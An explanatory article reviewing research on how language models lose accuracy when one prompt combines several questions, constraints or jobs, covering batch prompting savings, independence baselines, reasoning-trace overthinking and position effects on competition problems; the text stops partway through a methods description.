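# Why language models answer worse when several tasks are requested at once

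## What counts as several tasks at once, and how the loss is measured

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, respond in writing to a written request, called a prompt. Many prompts ask a model to do more than one thing, such as answer a list of questions, write an essay that follows a dozen rules, or sort and count a stack of documents. A model that reliably handles each part on its own often does worse on it when the prompt also includes the others. Researchers have been measuring this loss since 2023 and have proposed several causes.

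*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) gives an everyday example. A user pastes a batch of film reviews into a chat window and asks how many are positive. The model may return the wrong number, even though it labels each review correctly when the user sends them one at a time, and the reviews and the question about each one are the same in both cases.

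A *combined prompt* contains several tasks, rules or items, and *k* is the number of them. An *isolated prompt* contains only one task and serves as the baseline.

### How a model produces a response

Models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough rate of three-quarters of an English word per token. The response is also a list of tokens, as Anthropic's *tokens and embeddings* points out, and the model generates them one at a time. Each new token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has already written. The model therefore answers ten questions in one prompt in a single response rather than in ten separate processes, and by the time it gets to question seven, its text on the first six is part of its input.

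All of this text must fit into the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as everything the model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. Many recent Claude models have a window of a million tokens, of which ten exam questions fill a tiny fraction. The output also has its own, smaller limit.

Reasoning models write a *reasoning trace*, in which they work towards an answer, before answering. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. OpenAI does not show users the raw trace, but the tokens in it (*reasoning tokens*) occupy the context window and count as output.

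Users can influence the length of the reasoning trace with an effort setting, which has levels such as "low", "medium" and "high". Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low level the model still reasons about a hard problem, but less than it would at a higher one. The setting applies to the whole response, so it does not determine how the model divides its reasoning among ten tasks. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic advises users who choose low effort to add an explicit checklist if the task has multiple sections, presumably because the model otherwise treats some sections briefly or skips them.

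### Four kinds of combined prompt

The simplest kind is a set of **independent questions**. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) take *k* questions from one dataset, number them, and ask the model to answer all of them in order. They then split the response into *k* answers and grade each one. No question depends on the answer to another, so each could also be sent in its own prompt, which makes the comparison with isolated prompts very clean.

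A prompt can also ask for **one text under many constraints**, or rules that the response must obey. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) gives an example with four: write a short essay about renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, contains no word longer than eight characters, and includes the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". The user cannot split this work into four essays that obey one rule each, because all the rules apply to the same words. A longer synonym that avoids the letter "e", for example, may break the limit on word length. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) relates this structure to the "And" type in an earlier benchmark, ComplexBench, where every condition must hold at once. ComplexBench distinguishes this type from steps to follow in sequence and from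 instructions that apply only under some condition.

The film reviews belong to a different kind, **many items to process and total**. The model has to label every item and then add up the labels, and the user may see only the final number. That number can be wrong even if every label is right, because the model may miscount. It can also be right by luck, if the model mistakes one positive review for negative and one negative review for positive. To find out what happened, researchers have to ask for each item's label as well as the total, as Chen and colleagues do in one variant of their experiment.

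The last kind is a **list of different jobs**, such as summarising an email thread, pulling out the dates, translating the summary into Spanish and drafting a reply. The parts differ in kind and length, and some depend on others (a bad summary leads to a bad translation). The usual concern is that the response will omit part of the request, more than that it will get a part wrong. A missing date in a page of fluent prose is harder to spot than a missing answer in a numbered list.

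Real prompts mix these kinds. For example, an exam with strict rules about answer format is both a set of questions and a set of constraints.

### Two scores for the same responses

*Per-task accuracy* is the share of individual tasks the model answers correctly, or of individual rules it obeys. The *all-correct rate* is the share of whole responses in which every task is correct or every rule obeyed. Vasileva writes both in the same notation, in which each part of a response scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Per-task accuracy is the average of all these scores. The all-correct rate is the average, over responses, of the product of the *k* scores in each response, which is 1 only if all of them are 1.

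Per-task accuracy and the all-correct rate can differ widely, and neither determines the other. Suppose a model writes ten responses, each answering ten questions, and gets 95 of the 100 answers right, for a per-task accuracy of 95%. The all-correct rate is 90% if all five errors fall in one response, but 50% if they fall in five different responses.

Which score matters depends on what the user wants. Someone with ten unrelated questions can use nine good answers, but someone who needs a document to meet a house style, a length limit and a legal requirement has to fix or discard a draft that misses one of them.

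### The independence baseline

The all-correct rate falls as *k* grows even if nothing goes wrong with the model. Suppose that a model gets each of ten tasks right 95% of the time, and that a failure on one task makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.599, or about 60%.

Four responses in ten now contain an error, even though no individual task has become harder. The expected share of responses with no errors is called the *independence baseline*. It is the product of the per-task accuracies, whether or not they are equal.

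| Per-task accuracy | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states that if each of *N* steps in a chain fails independently with probability ε, all of them succeed with probability (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). The bound depends only on εN, the average number of errors per response. Ten tasks at 95% accuracy each give half an error on average and a bound of 61%, very close to the exact 60%. Once the average reaches one error per response, as with twenty tasks at 95%, a little over a third of responses have no errors. For ten tasks to all be correct 95% of the time, each needs an accuracy of about 99.5%.

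The same arithmetic applies to rules. *SWE-IF* (2025), a benchmark for code that has to satisfy added instructions, counts a task as passed only if the code meets every instruction, and it notes that each added instruction multiplies down the chance of success. A steep fall in such a score is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond ordinary error.

Real degradation shows up in per-question accuracy. If the model answers each question correctly 95% of the time when it is asked alone and 90% of the time when it is one of ten in a prompt, the questions have become harder for that model in that setting. Li and colleagues define a task's accuracy drop as its accuracy at size *k* minus its accuracy at size 1, which here is −5 percentage points. The expected all-correct rate falls much further, from 60% to 35%.

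The accuracies to multiply can come from isolated prompts or from the combined prompt. Accuracies from isolated prompts (95% in the example) give a baseline of 60%, the all-correct rate to expect if combining the tasks did no harm. Accuracies from the combined prompt (90%) give a baseline of 35%, the rate to expect if the tasks got harder but still failed independently. Suppose the model gets everything right in 35% of its responses. That is well below the first baseline, so combining the tasks did harm, but it matches the second, so there is no sign that the failures cluster.

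Failures cluster when parts share something. For example, one rule may require exactly five sentences, and another may require the first letters of the sentences to spell a five-letter word. A response with four sentences breaks both. Vasileva treats this overlap as a mechanical link between rules and distinguishes it from true interference, where trying to obey one rule makes another harder to obey. Shared failures raise the all-correct rate above the product of the individual success rates, because the same number of errors falls on fewer responses.

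### Other reasons for a lower score

A drop in per-task accuracy does not by itself show that the number of tasks caused it, because more tasks usually mean a longer prompt, and length alone may lower accuracy. Anthropic warns users that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows. To separate the two effects, researchers can lengthen the prompt without adding tasks. Chen and colleagues added filler to every item, a few stock sentences about green grass and blue sky repeated seven times, which raised the average item from about 136 tokens to 326 while the number of items stayed the same. If length lowers accuracy, the padded prompts should score lower. However, the filler was labeled as irrelevant, so it may be easier to ignore than real content. The same researchers also compared prompts made from the longest items in a dataset with prompts made from the shortest, which varies the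 length of text that the model needs.

A response stops when it reaches its token limit, even if some tasks remain unanswered. OpenAI notes that this can happen during the reasoning, before the user has received any visible answer. A limit that is generous for one task may be tight for many. Chen and colleagues allowed at most 20,000 output tokens, and their largest prompts held 2,000 items, which leaves ten tokens per item for a model that works through them one by one. Researchers can address this by setting the limit well above what the responses need and separately counting the responses that hit it, so that readers can see how much of the loss comes from truncation.

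Automatic grading can also introduce errors. If the software looks for ten letters on the last line and the model adds a closing remark, ten correct answers may be lost to one formatting error, whereas a prompt with a single task risks only one. Li and colleagues use the same template at every size, down to *k* = 1, where they change only the plural wording to the singular, and they count unreadable responses separately. Chen and colleagues also separate invalid outputs from wrong answers, and they allow up to three retries when the model produces an invalid one. It is sometimes hard to tell the two kinds of failure apart. The software may be unable to read a response with eight answers to ten questions, but Li and colleagues reasonably count it as a failure to do the task rather than a formatting error.

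Some studies use a second language model as the grader. This is risky because a grader that has to check twelve rules is also working on a combined prompt, and may make more mistakes for the same reason. Vasileva avoids the problem by using fixed programs that each check one rule.

If larger sets happen to contain harder questions, accuracy will fall with *k* even if the number of tasks has no effect. The best protection is to compare the model's accuracy on each task alone with its accuracy on the same task in a set. Researchers who keep only tasks that the model has already solved alone need fresh isolated runs for the baseline, since some of the earlier successes were luck. For rules, the equivalent is to vary only the number of rules, as *When Instructions Multiply* does by keeping the core task description the same. Vasileva draws the numbers inside the rules from the same range at every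 set size, so a required word count lies between 40 and 60 whether it is the only rule or one of twelve. Vasileva then tests whether the rules in larger sets have lower pass rates when each is given alone.

Rules can also contradict each other. No model can write exactly 50 words in six sentences of at least ten words each, so failures on such a set don't measure how the number of rules affects performance. Vasileva runs every set through a compatibility checker and discards the impossible ones before testing any model. At twelve rules, the checker rejects about 98% of the sets. Rules that conflict with many others rarely appear in the remaining sets, so the mix of rules changes as the number of rules, *k*, grows. Any comparison of difficulty across values of *k* therefore has to use the sets that pass the checker.

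## Batch prompting: when putting questions together costs little or helps

Researchers first combined questions to save money. A company that labels 10,000 customer messages one at a time has to send the same instructions 10,000 times, and if the instructions are long, repeating them accounts for most of the cost. *Batch Prompting* (Cheng, Kasai and Yu, 2023) proposed sending the instructions once for several questions.

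The prompt opens with the shared part, usually a description of the task and a few worked examples. The questions follow with numbered labels, and the model writes its answers under matching labels. A short program then splits the response at the labels and matches each answer to its question. In *BatchPrompt*, Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues (2023) found that models sometimes returned 15 answers to 16 questions when the items were not numbered. Cheng and colleagues grouped the worked examples the same way as the questions. With twelve examples and *k* = 4, the prompt shows three sets of four questions, each followed by its four answers, so the examples demonstrate the layout as well as the reasoning.

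### What it saves

If *k* questions are sent together, with a shared part *S* tokens long and *q* more tokens for each question, the input per question is *S*/*k* + *q* tokens. Lin and colleagues published token counts for 320 yes/no questions from a dataset called BoolQ, each with a short passage to read. Sending the questions one at a time took 384,946 input tokens, and sending them 32 at a time took 56,346. These totals imply a shared part of about 1,060 tokens and about 143 tokens for each passage and question.

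| Questions per prompt (*k*) | Shared tokens per question | Input tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,060 | 1,203 |
| 4 | 265 | 408 |
| 16 | 66 | 209 |
| 32 | 33 | 176 |
| 64 | 17 | 160 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few questions added to a prompt. Putting four questions in each prompt cuts the input by two-thirds, while going from 32 to 64 saves only another 16 tokens per question. If the instruction were a single line of 20 tokens, batching would save almost nothing, however many questions shared a prompt.

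The formula covers only input tokens. Batching doesn't reduce the number of tokens needed for the answers, which is why Cheng and colleagues advise against it for tasks with long outputs, such as writing stories.

### What it cost in accuracy

Cheng and colleagues tested batch prompting on ten datasets of common-sense questions, arithmetic problems and language-understanding tasks, mainly with Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on code. Putting six questions in each prompt cut the cost by up to a factor of five, and they describe the accuracy as comparable or better.

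That description uses the best value of *k* for each dataset, which a user would not know in advance. Codex averaged 71.4% on the ten datasets with one question per prompt and 70.4% with the best *k* for each. The loss is larger at a fixed *k*, with averages of 69.1% for two questions per prompt, 67.9% for four and 65.3% for six. It also varies widely between datasets. Going from one question per prompt to six left accuracy at 77.2% on one set of common-sense questions, but lowered it from 86.6% to 68.1% on AddSub, a set of simple addition and subtraction problems.

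Accuracy fell most when the questions were long. In one experiment, Codex wrote programs to answer questions about tables. When the prompt gave only the column names, about 24 tokens per table, accuracy fell from 45.7% with one question per prompt to 41.3% with six. When it also gave the column types and three rows of data, about 216 tokens per table, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 38.0%. The extra detail therefore improved accuracy when the prompt held one question but reduced it when the prompt held six.

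Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-4 at much larger batch sizes. The item lengths below are calculated from their token totals, as before.

| Task | Tokens per item | Accuracy alone | Accuracy at *k* = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are these two questions duplicates? (QQP) | about 40 | 87.2% | 85.9% |
| Does this sentence follow from that one? (RTE) | about 80 | 91.5% | 79.6% |
| Yes/no question about a passage (BoolQ) | about 143 | 90.6% | 74.4% |

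Three datasets are too few to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, but the order matches Codex's results on the tables. Batches of 64 questions also look like a poor choice compared with batches of 32. On BoolQ, GPT-4 still scored 88.1% at 32, and going to 64 saved another 16 tokens per question but lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

### Reordering and voting

Lin and colleagues noticed that a model could give different answers to the same question depending on its position in the prompt. Each answer depends on the ones before it, so reordering the questions changes the context for each one. To correct for this, they send the same set several times in shuffled orders and take the majority answer to each question. In one example, they asked whether the Song of Songs is in the Old Testament. Over five rounds, the question was in positions 1, 6, 4, 12 and 8 of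 a 16-question prompt, and the model answered yes, yes, no, yes and no. The majority answer, yes, is correct.

With 64 BoolQ questions per prompt, nine rounds of voting raised GPT-4's accuracy from 72.8% to 86.3%. (The 74.4% in the table is from when the model was also asked how confident it was.) But nine rounds at about 51,000 input tokens each use about 459,000 tokens, more than the 385,000 needed to ask each question separately, and the accuracy is still lower than with separate prompts.

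Early stopping fixes most of this. The model marks each answer "confident" or "not confident", and a question leaves the set once it has received the same confident answer two rounds in a row. Easy questions drop out after two rounds, so the hard ones are answered in a smaller set in later rounds, which probably helps them too. With 32 questions per prompt and up to five rounds, GPT-4 reached 90.9% using about 108,000 tokens, 28% of what it used when asked each question separately. Asking separately scored 90.6%, a difference of one question out of 320, so the two methods tied on accuracy. Starting with 64 questions per prompt lowered accuracy to 89.1% and raised token use to about 126,000 after seven rounds.

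Voting only works when answers are short enough to be judged the same or different, so it doesn't suit summaries or essays. It also assumes that the model is usually right, because otherwise the majority answer tends to be wrong. With 32 BoolQ questions per prompt, the weaker GPT-3.5 rose from 70.0% to 81.0% after seven rounds but fell to 77.8% after nine, and it stayed well below the 86.8% it scored when asked one question at a time.

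### Two opposite results from 2024

Son, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Inference*, combined different jobs rather than repeats of one job. They built 25 tasks, each with 200 examples and two or three sub-tasks on related material. In the isolated condition, the model did each sub-task in a separate prompt that included any earlier output. The score is the share of examples in which the model got every sub-task right.

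Combining helped the strongest models. Llama-2-Chat-70B, an open model from Meta, rose from 8.7% to 18.0%, and GPT-4 from 30.8% to 42.9%. Son and colleagues report gains of "up to 7.3% and 12.4%" for Llama and GPT-4, but they calculated those figures by subtracting an average over all 25 tasks from a score on only 13 of them. On the same tasks, the gains are 9.3 and 12.1 percentage points. Some smaller models got worse, such as Tulu-30B, which fell from 6.8% to 3.0%.

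Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) found the reverse in *Mosaic-IT*. They joined three, five or seven random instructions from a general test set into one prompt, and had a language model compare each answer with the answer to the same instruction sent alone. On their scale, 1 means that the combined prompt wins as often as it loses, and 0 means that it always loses.

| | Three instructions | Five | Seven |
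|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, score | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4-turbo, instructions missed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, score | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, instructions missed | 1.4% | 5.5% | 6.4% |

A score of 0.18 means that the combined answer won at most 9% of the comparisons. Shorter answers might be the reason, because a judge who compares two open-ended replies may prefer the fuller one even if neither contains a mistake. Omissions can't be the reason, since GPT-4-turbo answered every instruction and still did worse than GPT-3.5-turbo when each model's combined answers were compared with its own isolated answers. When the prompt specified a scrambled order for the answers, however, GPT-3.5-turbo missed 31% of the instructions at *k* = 7.

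### Do related sub-tasks explain the difference?

The obvious difference is that the sub-tasks in one experiment were related and the instructions in the other were not. Besides combining the sub-tasks of one example, Son and colleagues tried ordinary batch prompting on the same data, putting the same sub-task from several unrelated examples into one prompt. With batch prompting, GPT-4 scored 32.2% and Llama-2-Chat-70B 7.9%, both close to their scores when each sub-task had its own prompt. The large gains appeared only when the sub-tasks shared their material.

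Combining sub-tasks could help if a later one contains hints about an earlier one, but Son and colleagues found only small effects. When they added the second sub-task's instruction to the prompt for the first, GPT-3.5's score on the first rose from 44.6% to 46.3% in tasks with dependent steps. In tasks with independent parts, its score fell from 36.7% to 36.0%, although adding the second sub-task's source text raised it to 38.7%. Son and colleagues also read through 107 cases that GPT-4 got right only in the combined prompt. In a quarter of them, GPT-4 had not answered when prompted with the sub-task alone, apparently because it rejected all the options, and in another 8% it had given several answers. Adding a second sub-task seems to have made it clearer that the first had a single answer, though a better prompt for the first alone might have had the same benefit. More than half of the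 cases showed no pattern.

The two experiments also measure different things, since one scores short answers by exact match and the other uses a judge's preference between long ones. But Son and colleagues used a model as judge on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests that each come with a follow-up, and GPT-4's combined responses won 71.9% of the comparisons. So a judge does not automatically favour isolated answers, and related requests did well even when the answers were long. However, on translation and summary tasks with only loosely connected parts, GPT-4's score on the first part, measured by overlap with a reference text, fell from 0.47 to 0.39.

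Relatedness therefore probably explains much of the conflict, but it can't explain all of it, because the number of parts and the length of the answers also changed.

### Classification: the format of the answer

In *Evaluating LLMs with Multiple Problems at once* (2025), Wang, Kodner and Rambow gave seven models sets of 3 to 100 texts from six classification datasets. The tasks included judging whether a sentence is grammatical and which section of a newspaper a story belongs to. They kept the texts the same and changed how the models had to report their answers.

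When models wrote one label per text, in order, average accuracy fell only slightly, from 75.5% for texts given alone to 72.3% for texts given in sets. GPT-4 stayed near or above its single-text accuracy throughout. For each model and dataset, Wang and colleagues then picked the largest set size that kept at least 95% of the single-text accuracy. At those sizes, the cost per text fell by 31% to 82%.

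Accuracy dropped sharply when the model had to list the numbers of the texts that fit each label, as in "which of these reviews are positive, and which are negative?" Accuracy was 12 points lower than with one label per text when one prompt asked for all the lists, and 32 points lower when each list had a separate prompt. The gap appeared even with three or five texts, so the number of texts can't have caused it.

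The errors suggest that lists do worse because a model can put text 4 under both "positive" and "negative", or under neither, whereas writing one label per line gives every text exactly one label. Requesting each list in a separate prompt makes this worse because the model writes each list without the other in its context. It also gives each text more chances to be counted wrong, since every list must be right about it. If two lists are each right about a text 85% of the time, independently, both are right only 72% of the time. For the film reviews, asking for a label for each review is safer.

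Wang and colleagues also tested whether it matters how related the questions are, using short reasoning questions and two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B. The models answered up to ten questions from one dataset about as accurately together as alone, though accuracy tended to fall as the number of questions grew. When the prompt instead combined one question from each of up to ten datasets, accuracy was lower than the average for the same tasks done in isolation in 82% of cases, by 13.5 points on average. In the remaining cases it was higher, by only 2.9 points. These prompts also combined different answer formats (yes or no, a letter, a number), which may account for part of the loss.

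Grouping questions of the same kind seems to help more than grouping questions with similar content. When Cheng and colleagues sorted the questions within a dataset so that similar ones shared a prompt, accuracy was no better than with random groups, and on RTE it was 4 points worse. Deliberately varied groups didn't help overall either. They suspect that, in both cases, wrong answers early in a set can mislead the model on later questions. Grouping can also help at a later stage, when the model reviews its answers. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), reviewing questions in groups improved results on all six datasets tested, by 3.9% on average relative to reviewing each one separately.

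### Reasoning models and overthinking

Instructions often make up a small part of the cost of running a reasoning model, and the reasoning trace a large part. Combining questions can also shorten the trace. In *Reasoning Under Constraint*, Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025) measured this in the open model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1. They asked 100 questions from each of 13 benchmarks, both alone and in sets of 5, 10 or 15 from the same benchmark.

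Reasoning tokens per question fell by 76%, from about 2,950 when questions were asked alone to 710 when they were asked in sets of 15. Average accuracy rose from 75.0% to 79.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 75.0% to 77.1% for o1. Over a third of DeepSeek-R1's gain comes from one benchmark, SciTab, which asks whether a scientific table supports a claim. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on it jumped from 71% to 97%, while o1's went from 70% to 71%. Since only one model improved so much, the jump looks more like a problem with the runs where questions were asked alone than a benefit of batching. It is safer to conclude that average accuracy held steady.

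Srivastava and colleagues attribute the saving to less *overthinking*, meaning reasoning that continues after the model has found the answer. In one isolated run, DeepSeek-R1 had to join the last letters of "Oswaldo José Luis Sheldon Tara". It found the correct answer, "oésna", within a few hundred tokens, but then reasoned for over 5,000 more tokens about matters such as whether "é" counts as a separate letter, and the connection timed out before it gave an answer. Such runs count as wrong, so they lower the isolated score. When the question was batched with similar ones, DeepSeek-R1 answered it correctly without the extra reasoning.

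To measure rechecking more broadly, annotators read 500 traces and counted phrases such as "let me double-check", adjusting for trace length. When questions were asked in sets of five, the rate of rechecking fell by 60% in both models. The traces were also less than half as long, so the number of rechecks per question must have fallen by more than 60%. The figure for o1 is harder to interpret because the annotators could not see its raw trace and presumably worked from the reasoning it was prompted to write in its response.

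Asking for less reasoning worked much worse. Srivastava and colleagues added "Use no more than 100 tokens in thinking" to single-question prompts for two tasks. One was the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four given numbers.

| Game of 24 | DeepSeek-R1: accuracy | Reasoning tokens | o1: accuracy | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 97% | 2,301 | 96% | 2,361 |
| Alone, told to use at most 100 tokens | 85% | 1,256 | 45% | 1,952 |
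| Five per prompt | 97% | 586 | 97% | 638 |
| Fifteen per prompt | 95% | 171 | 96% | 246 |

Both models went far over the limit and lost accuracy anyway. The template for combined prompts had an extra instruction that stated the number of questions and told the model to plan ahead so as to "answer cheaply and efficiently", so some of the saving may come from that instruction rather than from combining the questions. Srivastava and colleagues offer several other explanations, for example that a short first answer sets the style for the rest, but they did not test them against each other.

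Many of the benchmarks are easy for these models, including school arithmetic, counting objects, joining last letters and the Game of 24. Both models scored 95% or more on all of these when questions were asked one at a time. A model that needs 200 tokens for a puzzle and normally uses 2,300 can cut many of them without losing accuracy. The harder benchmarks include graduate-level science questions and problems from the entrance exam for India's institutes of technology. Accuracy held up on these too, but reasoning on the entrance exam fell by only 26%, so the models either had less they could cut or cut a smaller share of it.

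Srivastava and colleagues reported only average scores on 100 questions per benchmark, so gains on some questions could hide losses on others. They did not separate the questions that a model reliably solves alone from the rest, and they never mixed benchmarks within a prompt. Their results therefore provide little evidence about problems that need most of the reasoning a model does when given them alone, and combining problems lowers accuracy on competition mathematics.

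## Competition problems and exams: which questions in a list suffer

A reasoning model can use thousands of tokens on one competition problem, so it has few to spare when a prompt contains several. *REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gave 34 models lists of such problems, along with easier ones for comparison. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presented the list as an exam, with points for each question and one token budget for the whole exam. In both experiments, models did worse on questions near the end of the list, though probably for different reasons.

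### Rotating each question through every position

Pan and colleagues build their prompts by sliding a window along a benchmark. With *k* = 3, the first prompt contains questions 1, 2 and 3, the second contains questions 2, 3 and 4, and the last two prompts wrap round to the beginning. A benchmark of 30 questions therefore gives 30 prompts, and every question appears once in each of the three positions, so if the last position is a bad one, every question is placed there equally often. The score is per-task accuracy.

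DeepSeek-R1's results depended heavily on the benchmark. The combined score is an average over four values of *k*.

| Benchmark | *k* | Alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 3 to 12 | 96.20% | 96.16% |
| MATH500 (mixed mathematics) | 3 to 9 | 97.00% | 92.09% |
| AMC23 (competition) | 3 to 9 | 93.75% | 81.80% |
| AIME24 (harder competition) | 2 to 5 | 81.66% | 52.49% |
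| AIME25 (the next year's papers) | 2 to 5 | 68.75% | 37.17% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 2 to 5 | 70.20% | 64.63% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 2 to 5 | 63.44% | 40.83% |

On GSM8K, the model lost almost nothing even with twelve questions in the prompt, which fits Srivastava and colleagues' finding that batching easy questions mostly removes wasted reasoning. On AIME24, it lost 29 percentage points with far fewer questions. Its accuracy was 66.67% with two questions, 57.78% with three, 54.17% with four and 31.33% with five.

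Multiplying the accuracy by *k* gives the average number of problems solved per prompt. For AIME25, the results are striking.

| Problems solved per prompt, AIME25 | *k* = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.27 | 1.10 |
| o4-mini | 0.80 | 1.05 | 1.60 | 1.97 | 1.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Gemini solved no more problems when given five than when given one. DeepSeek-R1 solved a little over one problem per prompt, whether the prompt contained two or five. Newer models have replaced all three, so these figures are a poor guide to how large the loss is today.

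A question's subject matters as well as its difficulty. R1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scored higher on MATH500's pre-calculus questions than on its pre-algebra questions when given one question at a time (98.2% against 94.3%). With nine questions per prompt, it scored lower on pre-calculus than on pre-algebra (90.7% against 92.5%). Its accuracy on algebra and number theory barely fell.

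Accuracy on isolated prompts was also a poor guide to accuracy on combined ones. R1-7B, a smaller model trained the same way, scored 93.0% on MATH500 with one question per prompt, close to R1-32B's 94.6%. On combined prompts, R1-7B averaged 66.8% and R1-32B 89.0%.

### What went wrong in the responses

Pan and colleagues sorted the errors of four models on AIME24 into six types:

- Output truncation: the response reaches the token limit.
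- Endless repetition: the model writes the same phrase or sentence over and over.
- Format violation: the answer is not in the required format.
- Question omission: the reasoning trace leaves out one or more of the questions.
- Summary error: the final response fails to report an answer that the model reached in its trace.
- Reasoning error: the model miscalculates or misunderstands something.

DeepSeek-R1's most common errors were omissions and faulty reasoning, at 42% together. Pan and colleagues describe that figure as a share of the performance loss, but they also call most other error types rare, which would leave over half of the loss unexplained. The figure is more likely a share of all answers, since DeepSeek-R1 got 47.5% of them wrong on average. Repetition and truncation were much more common in the smaller Light-R1-7B, at 48.9% together. None of the four models violated the format.

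In one response, R1-7B got the first problem wrong and stopped without mentioning the second, which was about sets of integers. The first problem required dividing a four-digit number by 1,000 and adding the quotient and remainder, but the model settled on 5694 and divided it by 100. In another response, it worked out that there were 294 paths across a grid, then solved a puzzle about rearranging the letters of "ROOT" that was not in the prompt, and reported 12 as its final answer to the grid problem. In a third, it finished one problem and then miscopied the next, replacing a question about a complex number with one about a function it had made up. Such mistakes suggest that working at length on one problem can make a model lose track of the others, though a few examples can't show how often this happens.

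The token limit explains very little of the loss in the two models that Pan and colleagues retested. When they raised it from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, R1-7B's combined score on AIME24 went from 16.5% to 16.2% and R1-32B's from 52.5% to 52.8%. R1-7B's lack of improvement is surprising, since truncation was common among the smaller models. One possible reason is that many truncated responses were stuck in loops, which would fill a limit of any size.

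Automatic grading explains more of the loss, at least on the easier problems. The main results rely on fixed rules to find each answer in the response. When a language model did this instead, R1-32B's combined score on MATH500 rose from 89.0% to 92.2%, which closes more than half of the gap to its isolated score (though the isolated score might also rise with the better method). On AIME24, where the model lost 20 points, the change recovered only about one. Some other results look odd enough to suggest a similar problem. Difficulty can't explain why Nemotron-Nano-8B fell from 91.4% to 18.7% on GSM8K with twelve questions per prompt but still scored 82.2% on the harder MATH500 with nine.

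### Early questions and easy questions

Models were most accurate on questions at the start of the prompt, and accuracy on later ones tended to fall as *k* grew. Earlier tests by Wang and colleagues found almost no effect of position, but those tests used simple classification tasks.

Pan and colleagues split responses to AIME24 by hand and counted the reasoning tokens for each question. DeepSeek-R1 and a Nemotron model, which did relatively well on combined prompts, wrote less about the first question when others followed it. R1-7B often used a large part of its trace on the first question. Pan and colleagues conclude that long work on early questions harms later ones by using up tokens they need and by filling the context with text that may disrupt later reasoning. They also blame omissions, which mostly affect later questions.

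The test with the longer limit doesn't fit well with the idea that early questions use up the tokens. If R1-7B had run out of tokens after the first question, quadrupling the limit should have helped. Perhaps models tend to stop after a certain amount of reasoning, whatever the limit. *R-HORIZON* (2025) reports something similar for chained problems, where each answer supplies a number for the next. With a 64,000-token limit, models often stopped after answering only some of the problems, and even DeepSeek-R1 spent more tokens on the early ones.

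Question order also matters. Pan and colleagues arranged the questions in each prompt from easy to hard or hard to easy, measuring difficulty by R1-7B's failure rate. The easy-to-hard order gave higher overall accuracy in every comparison. They suggest that starting with a hard problem leads to a long, repetitive trace, while starting with an easy one encourages a concise style that carries over to later questions.

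If so, models trained to reason briefly should lose less accuracy when a prompt contains several questions. Some developers train models by rewarding correct answers that use fewer tokens, a method called "long2short". L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max, a model trained this way, scored 83.4% on MATH500 with one question per prompt, the same as the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. With nine questions per prompt, it scored 67.1% and the other model 22.4%. The version of Efficient-R1-7B with the stronger length penalty scored lower than R1-7B with one question per prompt (88.2% against 93.0%) but much higher with nine (66.0% against 49.4%).

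Brevity lowers accuracy on easy questions, however. On GSM8K, the same version of Efficient-R1-7B averaged 80.4% on combined prompts, compared with 89.1% for R1-7B. Further training aimed only at correct answers to single questions tended to worsen results on combined prompts. AReaL-boba-RL-7B, a further-trained version of R1-7B, beat R1-7B by two points on MATH500 when questions were asked one at a time, but scored only 38.1% with nine questions per prompt.

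### An exam with one token budget

Unlike Pan and colleagues, Fan and colleagues asked models to ration their reasoning. They give the model each question's point value and a total budget of reasoning tokens, and tell it to maximise its score. Wrong answers aren't penalised, and the model may skip questions, take them in any order or return to them later. It reasons about the whole exam in one trace, which ends when the budget runs out. It then gives its final answers in a separate turn that doesn't count towards the budget.

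The questions come from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition problems, without the hardest ones. They are grouped into exams of 5, 10 and 20 questions, with 50 exams of each length. The seven models are five open ones with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two more recent ones, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Pro.

The questions are labelled Q1, Q2 and so on, and models usually write the label when they turn to a question. Fan and colleagues assign all the text between one label and the next to the question named first. If a trace contains 900 tokens after "Q1", 1,500 after "Q2" and 300 more after a second "Q1", they count 1,200 tokens for Q1 and 1,500 for Q2. This is only approximate, because a model can mention Q1 in passing while it works on Q2. They therefore count a question as worked on only if it received at least 200 tokens or appeared in at least two stretches of the trace. *Coverage*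 is the share of questions that meet this test.

To find out what determines effort, they used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. If models always wrote more about earlier questions, the correlation between effort and position would be −1. Chance could still mislead, because harder questions might happen to come early in some exams. They correct for this with a partial correlation:

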